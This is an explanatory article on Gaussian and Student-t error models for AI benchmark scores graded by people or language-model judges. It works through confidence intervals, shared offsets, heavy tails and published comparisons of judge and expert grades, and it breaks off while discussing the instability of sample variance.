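# Gaussian and heavy-tailed error models for AI benchmark scores graded by people or language models

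## Benchmark scores, grader errors and what a 95% range means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what an AI model can do, and its headline score is usually the average grade of the model's answers. Software can check a short numerical answer, but proofs, essays and legal opinions need a grader, who may be a person or a second language model, called a judge. Graders make mistakes, which affect the score. An error model is a probability distribution that describes how large these mistakes tend to be, and the range of uncertainty around a score depends in part on which distribution the analyst picks. The usual choice is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. A common alternative is the Student-t distribution, which assigns a higher probability to large mistakes.

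Suppose a grader gives a proof 6 points out of 7, the mark for a nearly complete solution, and an expert gives the same proof 0. The grader error is the grader's grade minus the reference grade, which is the grade the analyst treats as correct, usually from an expert or an adjudicated panel. Here the expert's grade is the reference, so the grader error is +6.

Disagreements of this size do occur, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports one in the opposite direction. The paper describes an automatic grader for olympiad-level proofs, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model had written an unusual geometry proof whose central lemma left out one condition. The expert gave the proof 6 because the lemma follows at once when the condition is restored. The automatic grader called the lemma false and gave 0, a grader error of −6. The grader could choose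 only among 7, 6, 1 and 0, so a different judgment about whether a proof basically works changes its grade by at least five points.

The reference grade can also be wrong. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), more than one expert graded 41% of the 435 machine-written proofs. These experts had practised together and had a marking scheme for each problem, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Graders can disagree more in law. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three human examiners gave one Thai bar exam essay 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the essay omitted the decisive section of the statute, while the one who gave 7 found that section implicit in the reasoning. A Claude model gave the same essay 5.5, so its grader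 error ranges from −2.5 to +4.5, depending on which examiner's grade is the reference.

### From single grades to an average

For each answer, the judge's grade equals the reference grade plus the grader error. Averaging both sides over all the answers gives

average judged score = true average + average grader error,

where the true average means the average of the reference grades. This is arithmetic and holds for errors of any shape. Errors that cancel do no harm to the average, and whatever fails to cancel goes straight into the score. Ma and colleagues call the average grader error the judge's bias, and on their 0–7 scale it ran from almost zero for the best-equipped judge to +2.6 for the worst.

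An analyst cannot observe the average grader error on a whole benchmark without paying experts to regrade everything. What analysts often have is a calibration sample, a small set of answers with both a judge's grade and a reference grade. It helps to split each grader error into two parts:

grader error = shared offset + individual part.

The shared offset is an error common to all answers graded by the same judge, with the same rubric or in the same laboratory, such as the error from a rubric that gives too much credit when steps are missing. The individual part differs from answer to answer and averages out to zero over many answers.

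### Three different 95% statements

In this example with invented numbers, a judge has graded 100 answers on the 0–7 scale, with an average grade of 4.2. The individual parts of its errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and its square is the variance. The reference grades have a standard deviation of 1.6 points because some answers are better than others, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the quality of the answers.

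The error range is the interval that should contain a stated share, here 95%, of the errors in single grades. A Gaussian fit is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the observed errors, and its 95% range is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. For this judge, that is 2.35 points either side of its average error. Grading more answers gives a more precise estimate of the range's width but does not make the range narrower, because each new grade is as unreliable as the earlier ones.

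The uncertainty of the average is a different quantity. The variances of the reference grades and the individual errors add up to 1.6² + 1.2² = 4, so the judged grades have a standard deviation of 2. Dividing this by the square root of the number of answers gives a standard error of 0.2, which is how much the average would typically vary if the test were repeated with new questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for benchmark scores, assuming the questions are a random draw from an unseen population of similar ones. It takes the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as the 95% confidence interval, which in this example runs from 3.81 to 4.59.

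The 95% in a confidence interval describes the method. If many researchers drew fresh questions and built an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the average they were estimating. Statisticians call that share the coverage. Similarly, an error range with 95% coverage contains 95% of single errors. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI laboratories commonly plot a narrower range, one standard error either side of the score, often without a label. That range has a coverage of about 68%, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly contains the average.

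Neither calculation covers the shared offset. If a judge adds half a point to every grade, the average rises by half a point, but the standard deviation and standard error stay the same. The confidence interval above is therefore for the average this judge would give over an endless supply of similar questions, and experts might give a different average. To put a range on the offset, an analyst needs outside evidence, such as a calibration sample or a comparison of several judges. If such evidence suggests that the offsets of similar judges are roughly Gaussian around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 95% range for the offset is plus or minus 0.59 points.

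| 95% range for | With 100 answers | With 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single grader error, around the judge's average error | ±2.35 | ±2.35 |
| The average score, as this judge grades | ±0.39 | ±0.04 |
| The shared offset | ±0.59 | ±0.59 |

On the larger benchmark, the confidence interval looks extremely precise, but it leaves out an offset about fifteen times as wide. A quoted "95% range" for a judged score could mean 0.04 points or 2.35 points unless the writer says which of these quantities it refers to.

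### Why averages are easier than single errors

The number 1.96 comes from the Gaussian, and its use for an average rests on the central limit theorem. The theorem states that the average of many independent draws from one distribution with finite variance is approximately Gaussian, whatever the shape of that distribution. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) applies it to questions drawn from an imagined "question universe". If the benchmark were repeated with new draws, its scores would form a bell curve around the average over all possible questions. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, and Miller finds that they can make standard errors up to three times as large as the simple formula gives. The theorem also requires enough questions, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by Bowyer and colleagues (2025) advises against relying on it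 below a few hundred. Because the theorem applies only to averages, it gives no reason to expect single grader errors to be Gaussian, and a range for those errors depends on their actual distribution.

Skewness and kurtosis are two standard measures of that shape. To calculate either, we first express each error as a number of standard deviations from the mean. Skewness is the average of the cubes of these numbers. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the large errors are mostly upward. Kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers. It is 3 for a Gaussian, but a few very large errors can make it much higher because fourth powers grow so fast.

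A second invented judge is exactly right on 96 answers out of 100, six points too high on two and six points too low on two. Its errors have a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 1.2 (the same as in the example above), a skewness of zero and a kurtosis of 25. Under a Gaussian with that standard deviation, an error of six points or more in either direction would occur about once in 1.7 million grades, but this judge makes four in 100. If all four errors were upward, the skewness would be 4.7 and the average error +0.24. Real judges' errors are less regular, but *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a "long tail of severe misjudgments" when language models grade school mathematics.

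### Heavy tails on a bounded scale

Statisticians would call the second judge's errors heavy-tailed only in a loose sense. Strictly, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and the standard examples are power laws. Under a power law with exponent 3, doubling the size of an error always makes it eight times as rare, whereas under a Gaussian, an error of six standard deviations is more than a million times as rare as one of three.

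Grader errors cannot follow a power law indefinitely, because the grading scale limits their size. On a 0–7 scale, no error can exceed seven points in either direction. Calling grader errors heavy-tailed therefore means only that large errors are more common than they would be under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Errors on a bounded scale always have finite variance, so the central limit theorem eventually applies to their average if they are independent. Finite variance alone does not determine how many errors must be averaged before the Gaussian approximation becomes accurate.

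### The Student-t distribution and its two uses

The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped and symmetric like the Gaussian, with a third parameter that controls the tails. For a grader error e, its density, in the form that both Distribution Explorer's *Student-t distribution* and Stan's *Student-t distribution* give, is

f(e) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) · σ · √(πν)) × (1 + (e − μ)² / (νσ²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

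Here μ is the centre, σ is the scale, which sets the width of the peak, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the number of degrees of freedom. Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and everything before the multiplication sign is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. Far from the centre, the last factor shrinks like a power of the distance, so the Student-t is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A smaller ν means heavier tails, and as ν grows, the curve approaches the Gaussian.

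This distribution can arise from Gaussian errors whose variance changes at random from answer to answer. That is plausible for grading, because some answers are easy to mark and others leave a grader almost guessing.

The variance of the Student-t is

σ² × ν/(ν − 2),

and this holds only for ν above 2. At or below 2 the variance is infinite or undefined. The scale is thus smaller than the standard deviation, and at low ν the difference is considerable: at ν = 3 the standard deviation is 1.73 times the scale, at ν = 10 about 1.12 times. A Student-t with ν = 3 and a scale of 0.7 has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the figure in both invented examples. It also places roughly 0.2% of errors beyond seven points, where no real error can fall. That is a small flaw in the model, though it grows as ν falls.

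The name "Student's t" causes confusion because it has two uses that share a formula but serve different purposes. The older use is to correct for an unknown variance. William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student" while working at the Guinness brewery, wanted to draw conclusions from small samples. An analyst who estimates the standard deviation from the same n observations as the average will sometimes get it too low, and the multiplier 1.96 is then too small. If the observations are Gaussian, the right multiplier comes from a Student-t with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.26 for 10 observations and 1.98 for 100, so the correction soon becomes negligible as the sample grows. The degrees of freedom here depend only on the sample size, not on how often a grader blunders.

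The other use is to model the errors themselves, with ν fitted to the data. *Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this use in linear regression, where the aim is to keep a few outliers from distorting the estimates. A small ν protects against outliers but wastes information if the errors are close to Gaussian. Unlike n − 1, a fitted ν stays low as the sample grows if large errors keep appearing at the same rate. A "t-interval" reported for an average over 100 answers almost certainly uses Gosset's correction and makes practically no allowance for heavy tails.

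A common claim about judged benchmarks is that a Gaussian 95% range is too narrow, because graders are usually nearly right but occasionally badly wrong, and that a fitted Student-t error model gives a wider, better range. In terms of coverage, this means that the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations contains fewer than 95% of single grader errors, and that the Student-t range comes closer to 95%. Separate evidence is needed to show whether anything similar holds for the confidence interval of an average score or for a shared offset.

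## How grader and judge errors are distributed

Published comparisons of grades mostly support the idea that graders are usually nearly right and occasionally badly wrong. They also show features that neither a Gaussian nor a Student-t distribution has, such as a large share of errors that are exactly zero and lopsided errors from lenient judges.

### Why errors have long tails

One of the worst grading errors in RealMath-Eval, the school-mathematics data set of Mao and colleagues, came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A student had replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. The expert gave the answer 2 points out of 14. Gemini identified the mistake in its explanation but gave 11. The nine-point difference arose because Gemini gave credit for later steps that followed from the wrong function, and the expert did not.

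Other large errors arise before grading, when a bad transcription gives the judge something the student did not write. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used language models to grade calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. A model first transcribed each student's handwriting, and reviewers found about 12% of the transcriptions problematic. Nested fractions caused many of the failures.

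Some kinds of answer are also harder to grade than others. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, studied judges that grade answers about images on a scale from 1 to 5. For one of these judges, ranges meant to contain the human grade 90% of the time were on average 2.1 points wide for questions about aesthetics and 3.5 points wide for infographics.

All of this makes some grades much less reliable than others, and that alone produces long tails. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a judge's errors follow a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the 80% of answers that are easy to grade, and another centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the rest. The overall variance is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.45, so the overall standard deviation is 1.2 points, as for the invented judges in the previous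 section. The mixture has 83% of its errors within one point of zero and 3.0% beyond three standard deviations, compared with 59% and 0.27% for a single Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

The same thing happens whenever Gaussians with a common centre but different variances are mixed together. If V is the variance of the error on a given answer, the kurtosis of all the errors together is

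3 × (average of V²) / (average of V)².

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the kurtosis is at least 3. It equals 3 only if every answer has the same V.

The mixture is a Student-t distribution when νσ²/V follows a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of ν squared draws from a standard Gaussian). V varies widely from answer to answer when ν is small and is nearly constant when ν is large. Nothing about grading makes this pattern more plausible than the two-group one above, so the Student-t is best seen as a convenient approximation.

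### Four judges on 224 student answers

RealMath-Eval contains 16 student answers to each of 14 high-school exam problems, 224 in all. An expert graded every answer. Mao and colleagues then gave four judges the problem, the student's answer and a reference solution with marks for each step, and asked them to reason through the answer before scoring it. The table gives the share of grades that were too high or too low by at least a given number of points.

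| Judge | Exactly right | 1+ | 2+ | 3+ | 4+ | 5+ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 62.1% | 26.3% | 11.2% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 62.3% | 28.7% | 12.6% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 66.1% | 41.1% | 21.4% | 11.2% | 7.6% | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 74.1% | 48.7% | 30.8% | 20.5% | 11.2% | 7.57 |
| Rounded Gaussian with Qwen's spread | 24.0% | 76.0% | 35.9% | 12.6% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 2.67 before rounding |

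For comparison, the bottom row shows what a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of √2.67 = 1.63 points predicts, with each error rounded to the nearest whole point because the judges' errors are all whole numbers. Qwen was exactly right far more often than this Gaussian predicts. It made fewer errors of one to three points and more of four points or above. Errors of five points or more were three times as common as predicted.

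That last comparison rests on only four answers out of 224 (1.8%). The Gaussian predicts 1.3 on average, and if it were correct, four or more would still occur about one time in 22. The surplus of exact grades is much stronger evidence against the Gaussian, with 85 observed and about 54 predicted.

The two curves cross near the limits of the 95% range. The Gaussian 95% range for Qwen is plus or minus 1.96 × 1.63 = 3.2 points, which covers all errors of three points or less, or 96.0% of Qwen's errors. A Gaussian can therefore give a roughly correct 95% range even when a judge's errors clearly differ from it in the middle and in the far tail.

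How extreme a five-point error is depends on the judge. DeepSeek's root mean squared error is 2.75 points, so an error of five is less than two standard deviations out. A rounded Gaussian predicts that 10.2% of DeepSeek's errors will be at least that large, close to the observed 11.2%. Gemini is more like Qwen, with 2.2% of its errors at least that large against a predicted 0.9%. Its error of +9 on the trigonometry answer would occur less than once in a million grades under the Gaussian, and it accounts for about an eighth of Gemini's total squared error.

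Changing the prompt did little to reduce large errors. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify each step before scoring, the share of errors of two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Showing it two graded answers to the same problem lowered the share only to 26.0%. All four judges date from late 2025 or early 2026, so current models may do better.

Benchmarks for AI models mostly need grades for AI-written answers, and the judges graded these more accurately. Qwen was off by two points or more on 17.4% of AI-written answers, compared with 26.3% of human-written answers to the same problems. Errors of five points or more fell only from 1.8% to 1.4%, and one grade on an AI-written answer was off by at least ten points. Those percentages represent four answers and three answers, which are too few to tell whether extreme errors became rarer.

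Human graders did far better on this material. A second expert graded 50 of the student answers without seeing the first expert's grades. The two agreed exactly on 82% and were one point apart on the rest. The true rate of two-point disagreements is therefore unlikely to be above about 6%, so an ambiguous marking scheme cannot explain the judges' rates of 26% and more. The sample is much too small to rule out rare blunders. If the second expert made five-point errors as often as Qwen, there would be a 40% chance of seeing none in 50 answers.

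### The ratio of mean absolute to root mean squared error

Many studies of grading report only the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. Dividing the mean absolute error by the root mean squared error gives a rough measure of how heavy the tails are, without requiring the individual grades.

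For a Gaussian centred on zero, the ratio is √(2/π), or 0.80. For a Student-t centred on zero, with ν above 2, it is

2√(ν − 2) × Γ((ν+1)/2) / ((ν − 1) × √π × Γ(ν/2)).

This gives a ratio of 0.71 for ν = 4 and 0.64 for ν = 3. When errors are Gaussian, a nonzero average error raises the ratio, so a consistently lenient or harsh judge would not produce a low value.

When errors are whole numbers, the mean absolute error equals the share of errors of at least one point, plus the share of at least two, and so on. An error of three points is counted in the first three shares, so it adds three to the total. For Qwen the shares up to five points sum to 0.621 + 0.263 + 0.112 + 0.040 + 0.018 = 1.05, and dividing by the root mean squared error of 1.63 gives about 0.65. Larger errors can add only a little to this sum given Qwen's mean squared error, and including them brings the ratio to 0.66, the same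 as Gemini's.

A low ratio does not always mean large errors, because the ratio compares the errors with their own spread, and many exact zeros lower it just as a long tail does. Rounding to whole points alone lowers the ratio for a Gaussian with Qwen's spread from 0.80 to 0.77. In a more extreme case, the second expert in RealMath-Eval, nine of the 50 grades differed by one point and the rest not at all. The mean absolute error is therefore 0.18 and the root mean squared error 0.42, which gives a ratio of 0.42, far below that of any judge. Estimating ν properly requires the individual errors.

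### Exam marks and calculus quizzes

An earlier study, *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error* (Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues, 2024), allows the same calculation for people and a model grading the same answers. It used 1,600 answers from past exams in 16 university courses, with the official exam grades as the reference. Four tutors and a language model that the researchers had trained on other exam answers graded them again without seeing the official grades. The errors here are fractions of each question's maximum mark.

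The model had a mean absolute error of 0.183 and a root mean squared error of 0.284, a ratio of 0.64. For the tutors, these were 0.289 and 0.412, a ratio of 0.70. For the model, 95% of errors were no larger than 0.556, and 1.96 times its root mean squared error is 0.557. As with Qwen, the ratio is low and the Gaussian 95% range is almost exactly the right width. For the tutors, the same calculation gives 0.81, but the observed 95th percentile was 1.0, and about one re-grade in twenty differed from the official grade by the full mark for a question.

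Some of that tail came from particular tutors. In six of the 16 courses, the tutor's grades were so far from the official ones that Gobrecht and colleagues repeated the analysis without those courses. The tutors' root mean squared error then fell to 0.321 and the 95th percentile to 0.68. The errors of a pool of graders can therefore have long tails because a few of the graders are unreliable.

Combining questions with different maximum marks also lowers the ratio. An 18-point question allows much larger errors than a 6-point question, so pooling the two mixes a wide distribution with a narrow one. In Gobrecht and colleagues' separate test on courses that were new to the model, the ratio is 0.60 for errors in raw points and 0.64 for errors as fractions of the maximum mark. Different maximum marks explain only part of the low ratio, because it stays below the Gaussian value even among questions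 with the same maximum, at 0.61 for 6 points, 0.66 for 8, 0.69 for 10 and 0.74 for 18.

The calculus quizzes provide a much larger sample, with 3,945 pairs of grades from the AI system and a teaching assistant. The differences have a sharp peak at zero and small tails on both sides. On average, the AI's grade was 0.40 points lower, with a standard deviation of 1.12 points. That spread is considerable, since the questions Yu and colleagues reproduce were worth only three or four points. The mean absolute error, weighted by the number of answers in each quiz, is 0.70, and the root mean squared error is √(1.12² + 0.40²) = 1.19, so their ratio is 0.59. The average error ranged from −0.71 to +0.23 across the ten quizzes, so some of the apparent tail may reflect differences between quizzes.

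The errors of judges grading answers about images come closest to a Gaussian distribution. These judges were inaccurate, with between 24% and 30% of their grades off by two points or more. But errors on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot exceed four points, and the ordinary errors are already so large that they leave little room for a heavy tail. The root mean squared errors, approximated from the shares that Kumar and colleagues report, give ratios between 0.71 and 0.74.

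| Errors | Mean absolute error divided by root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.80 |
| Gaussian with Qwen's spread, rounded to whole points | 0.77 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.71 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.64 |
| Answers about images, three judges | 0.71–0.74 |
| University exams, tutors | 0.70 |
| School mathematics, Qwen and Gemini | 0.66 |
| University exams, language model | 0.64 |
| Calculus quizzes, AI system | 0.59 |
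| School mathematics, second expert | 0.42 |

Human graders' errors can also have long tails, although the check on 50 answers in RealMath-Eval was reassuring. Gobrecht and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Michael Mohler and Rada Mihalcea in which two people graded answers in introductory computer science on a five-point scale. They gave the same grade on 57% of the answers and differed by four points or more on 3%.

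### Lenient judges and missing grades

The Gaussian and the Student-t are both symmetric, but grader errors often are not. Mao and colleagues describe four of Gemini's misjudgments, with errors of +9, +6, +5 and +5. Gemini made only five errors that large in either direction, and at least four of them were too generous. In three of the four cases described, Gemini accepted incomplete work or treated a serious gap as a small one.

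The ends of the scale cause some of this asymmetry. A grader can only err upward when the reference grade is 0 and only downward when it is the maximum. Kumar and colleagues found that answers with the lowest human grade often received about 3 out of 5, while the best answers were graded too low. Hard benchmarks contain many poor answers, so most of the room for error is above the correct grade. In Ma and colleagues' proof-grading study, when a judge based on OpenAI's o3 had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, it graded proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points too high by an average of 1.7 points. When it had both and its results from several runs were combined, its large errors were too low about as often as too high.

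Judges can also differ in their errors when they work from the same instructions. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three inexpensive judges on 1,000 olympiad proofs with human grades. A proof passed if it received at least 6 points out of 7. Google's Gemma passed 183 proofs that the human grader had failed, and failed about 16 that the human had passed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 63 mistakes in each direction. Yet on a subset of 400 proofs, DeepSeek's grades were 0.79 points too low on average, while Gemma's were 0.51 too high. DeepSeek's low grading must occur mostly where it does not change whether a proof passes, such as a 1 for a proof that deserved 4. A judge's average error therefore does not determine whether the tail of its errors is lopsided.

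The permitted grades also affect the shape of the error distribution. Luong and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human experts on 840 proofs, written by 14 models for the 60 problems in the IMO-ProofBench benchmark. The most common disagreement was between "incorrect" and "partial", which are worth 0 and 1 points. Because the automatic grader has no grade between 1 and 6, its errors tend to be either very small or very large. A histogram of such errors can have separate bumps far from zero, which a bell-shaped curve cannot reproduce.

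Luong and colleagues report that their automatic grader tends to give too many points. In one example, a proof argued that if A is at least B and A is at least C, then B is at least C. This is false, and the human grader gave the proof 0, but the automatic grader accepted the step. Such errors are hidden when grades are averaged by model. Across the 14 models, average automatic and human grades correlated at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones.

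Restricting the grades to 0, 1, 6 and 7 creates some error even for a perfect judge. Luong and colleagues put this error at an average of 0.27 points, or 3.9% of the scale, on the 1,000 proofs that Grayzel later used. Grayzel found 45 proofs that all three judges passed but the human grader failed. The human had given 32 of them 4 or 5 points, grades that the judges could not choose. Luong and colleagues had selected roughly equal numbers of proofs from four grade bands, so intermediate grades may be more common in this set than on an ordinary benchmark.

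### Mistakes in the reference grade

A large mistake in the reference grade lengthens the tail of the observed errors just as a large mistake by the judge does. If the reference grade is five points too low, an accurate judge appears five points too generous. When the two kinds of mistake are independent, their variances add, so the observed errors are more spread out than the judge's own mistakes.

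In the calculus study, the AI system's measured error depended on whose scores were used as the reference. Its grades were on average 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants'. But when Yu and colleagues asked independent reviewers to check 3,851 of the AI's grades, the differences from the reviewers' scores centred on zero, and more than 90% were within one point. Some of the gap with the teaching assistants may therefore have come from their leniency. The second comparison probably overstates the AI's accuracy, though, because the reviewers were examining its output and used its marking scheme.

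Grayzel tried to settle disputes by having a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade 40 proofs on which the three judges' joint verdict differed from the human's, without seeing either verdict. Its grades matched the judges' on 18 proofs and the human's on 22. Many of the disputes were about conventions, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The nearly even split suggests that many of these disagreements are not simple mistakes by the judges, although another language model's opinion does not establish which grade is right.

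Regrading the answers on which the judge and the reference disagree most takes little work and finds mistakes in the reference. Mao and colleagues corrected some of the original teachers' grades this way before producing their final results. This kind of review misses answers for which the judge's grade and the reference grade are wrong in the same direction, because these look like agreement.

Analysts need paired grades for individual answers to examine the shape of the error distribution. The 435 proofs of Ma and colleagues and the 1,000 olympiad proofs both have published human grades. Grayzel ran the same three judges on both sets, and Gemma went from worst to best while DeepSeek went from best to worst. An error distribution measured on one benchmark may not apply to another, even with the same judge and instructions.

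### Severe mistakes by the model under test

A different kind of long tail appears in research on how serious AI models' own mistakes are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 openly available models and scored each answer for severity, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes,

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

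where N(m) is the number of mistakes with a severity of at least m. A smaller b means that severe mistakes are relatively more common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly, but their values of b were 0.66 and 1.12. By this formula, each additional point of severity makes mistakes about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Wang calls a severity distribution heavy-tailed if it falls off more slowly than an exponential curve over the available scores, and counts 17 of the 21 models as meeting that description.

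The severity of a model's mistakes is different from the error in grading them, so a heavy-tailed severity distribution is no reason to choose a Student-t for a judge's errors. If a model fabricates a court ruling and the grader gives the answer the severity score it deserves, the grading error is zero. A model that makes only trivial mistakes can still receive grades that are far off.

Grading errors can, however, distort measured severity. In a manual check, Wang found that about a third of the language-model judges' scores of 2, the level of a moderate factual error, were too severe, compared with 14% for human raters. An analyst who sees a cluster of serious mistakes in a model's results needs reference grades to tell how much of it comes from the judge rather than the model.

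## When a Gaussian fit gets the 95% error range wrong

Mao and colleagues found that real judges' errors have a long tail of severe misjudgments. A Gaussian 95% range fitted to such errors can be too narrow, too wide or about right, because large errors increase the standard deviation and therefore widen the range.

An analyst fits a Gaussian by computing the mean and variance of the grader errors in a calibration sample. The sample variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of errors.

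Suppose that a judge's errors on ten answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, are 0, 1, −2, 3, −1, 2, −3, 0, 1 and 19. Their mean is 2, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 350, of which the last error contributes 289. The sample variance is 350/9 = 38.9 and the standard deviation is 6.2, so the Gaussian 95% range, 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, runs from −10.2 to +14.2. Without the last error, the range would run from −3.6 to +3.8, which is less than a third as wide.

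### Student-t errors with a known variance

If the analyst knows the variance exactly, only the shape of the distribution can make the range wrong. Student-t errors with a scale of 1 have a variance of ν/(ν − 2), so the Gaussian fit gives a 95% range of ±1.96 × √(ν/(ν − 2)). A 99% range uses 2.576 instead of 1.96. The table compares the half-widths of these ranges (the distance from the centre to either end) with the true half-widths, taken from the US standards agency NIST (2015).

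| ν | 95%, Gaussian fit | 95%, true | 99%, Gaussian fit | 99%, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.39 | 3.18 | 4.46 | 5.84 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 2.78 | 3.64 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 3.33 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 2.88 | 3.17 |

At ν = 3, the Gaussian 95% range is 7% too wide and contains 95.7% of errors. At ν = 4 it is almost exactly right. For larger ν it is too narrow by at most 2%, and contains at least 94.6% of errors. As ν falls towards 2, the tails get heavier, the variance grows without limit, and the range becomes far too wide. At ν = 2.1 it is more than twice as wide as it should be.

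The 99% range is clearly too narrow at every ν in the table. For ν between 3 and 5, about 2.1% of errors fall outside it, about twice the intended 1%.

The two levels differ because a heavy-tailed distribution has more small errors, more very large errors and fewer moderate ones than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. *Variation comparison between infinitely divisible distributions and the normal distribution* (2023) proves that, for every whole-number ν from 3 upwards, a Student-t has a larger share within one standard deviation of its centre than the Gaussian's 68.27%. At ν = 3, the share is 81.8%. Because the Student-t also has more very large errors, the two shares must be equal at some wider range, and for many Student-t distributions this happens close to the 95% limit.

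Banks estimate rare losses in the same way, and *A Non-Gaussian Approach to Risk Measures*, by Bormetti, Cisana and colleagues, gives the ν at which a Gaussian and a Student-t with equal variance have the same limit. With 2% of the distribution beyond the limit on one side, the crossing is at ν = 3.21, and with 3% it is at 5.28. A two-sided 95% range leaves 2.5% on each side, which fits the crossing near 4 in the table above. With 1% beyond the limit, the crossing is at 2.44, so a Gaussian 99% range, which leaves 0.5% on each side, is too narrow for any ν above 2.44. With 5% beyond it, the crossing is far above 100, so a Gaussian 90% range is too wide for practically any Student-t.

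Farther out, even slight departures from the Gaussian matter. *Matching Bayesian and frequentist coverage probabilities* (2021) gives the example of a t-distribution with ν = 100, which is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian near the centre. Its range has to extend 5.29 standard deviations to contain the same share of the probability as five standard deviations of a Gaussian.

### How common the unreliable grades are

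Grader errors may follow some other heavy-tailed shape, and then the result at 95% can be different. Suppose a judge grades on a scale from 0 to 100. On 95% of answers its errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and on the other 5% they have a standard deviation of 20 points. Both groups are Gaussian and centred on zero. The overall variance is

0.95 × 3² + 0.05 × 20² = 28.55,

so the standard deviation is 5.3 points and the Gaussian 95% range is ±10.5. That is too wide, since ±7.3 would contain 95% of the errors. At 99% the Gaussian range is about ±14, and the true one is about ±26.

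Changing only the share of answers with the wider errors gives these 95% ranges:

| Share with wider errors | Gaussian fit | True range | Errors inside the Gaussian range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±7.0 | ±6.1 | 97.4% |
| 5% | ±10.5 | ±7.3 | 97.0% |
| 10% | ±13.6 | ±13.5 | 95.0% |
| 20% | ±18.3 | ±23.0 | 92.8% |

When unreliable grades are rare, they inflate the variance but are too few to move the true 95% limit much. Once they make up a fifth of all grades, most of them must fall inside the true 95% range, and the Gaussian range becomes too narrow. Similarly, for the judge in the previous section with 80% easy answers and 20% hard ones, the Gaussian 95% range is ±2.4 points and contains about 93% of the errors, while the true range is ±2.9.

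The shortfall can be larger if the large errors are all about the same size. A judge that is exactly right on 80% of answers and six points off on the rest, equally often in each direction, has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Its Gaussian 95% range of ±5.3 points contains only the 80% of grades that are exactly right. Chebyshev's inequality limits the shortfall. For any error distribution with a finite variance, at least 74% of errors fall within 1.96 true standard deviations of the mean.

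Among the measured errors in the previous section, the Gaussian 95% range was about right for Qwen and too narrow for the human tutors.

### Small samples miss rare errors

Analysts have to estimate the variance from a calibration sample, which may contain none of the rare large errors. In the example where 5% of answers have the wider errors, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them. The sample standard deviation is then about 3 points, and the Gaussian 95% range is about ±5.9 points. This range contains only 91% of the judge's errors.

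With a sample of 20 errors, Gosset's small-sample correction raises the multiplier for a single new error from 1.96 to 2.14. This widens the range to ±6.4, which is still short of ±7.3 because the correction assumes that all the errors come from one Gaussian.

Samples that do include a large error can give a range that is too wide. If 19 errors are ordinary and one is 40 points, the range is about ±18, compared with the true ±7.3. The sample variance is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples of 20 is the true variance, 28.55. But a few very high values pull this average up, and the median sample variance is only about 14. About half of all samples of 20 give a range narrower than the true one, and many of the others give one that is much too wide.

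Kurtosis determines how unstable the sample variance is. With n independent errors and kurtosis κ, its standard error as a fraction of the true variance is approximately

√((κ − 1)/n).

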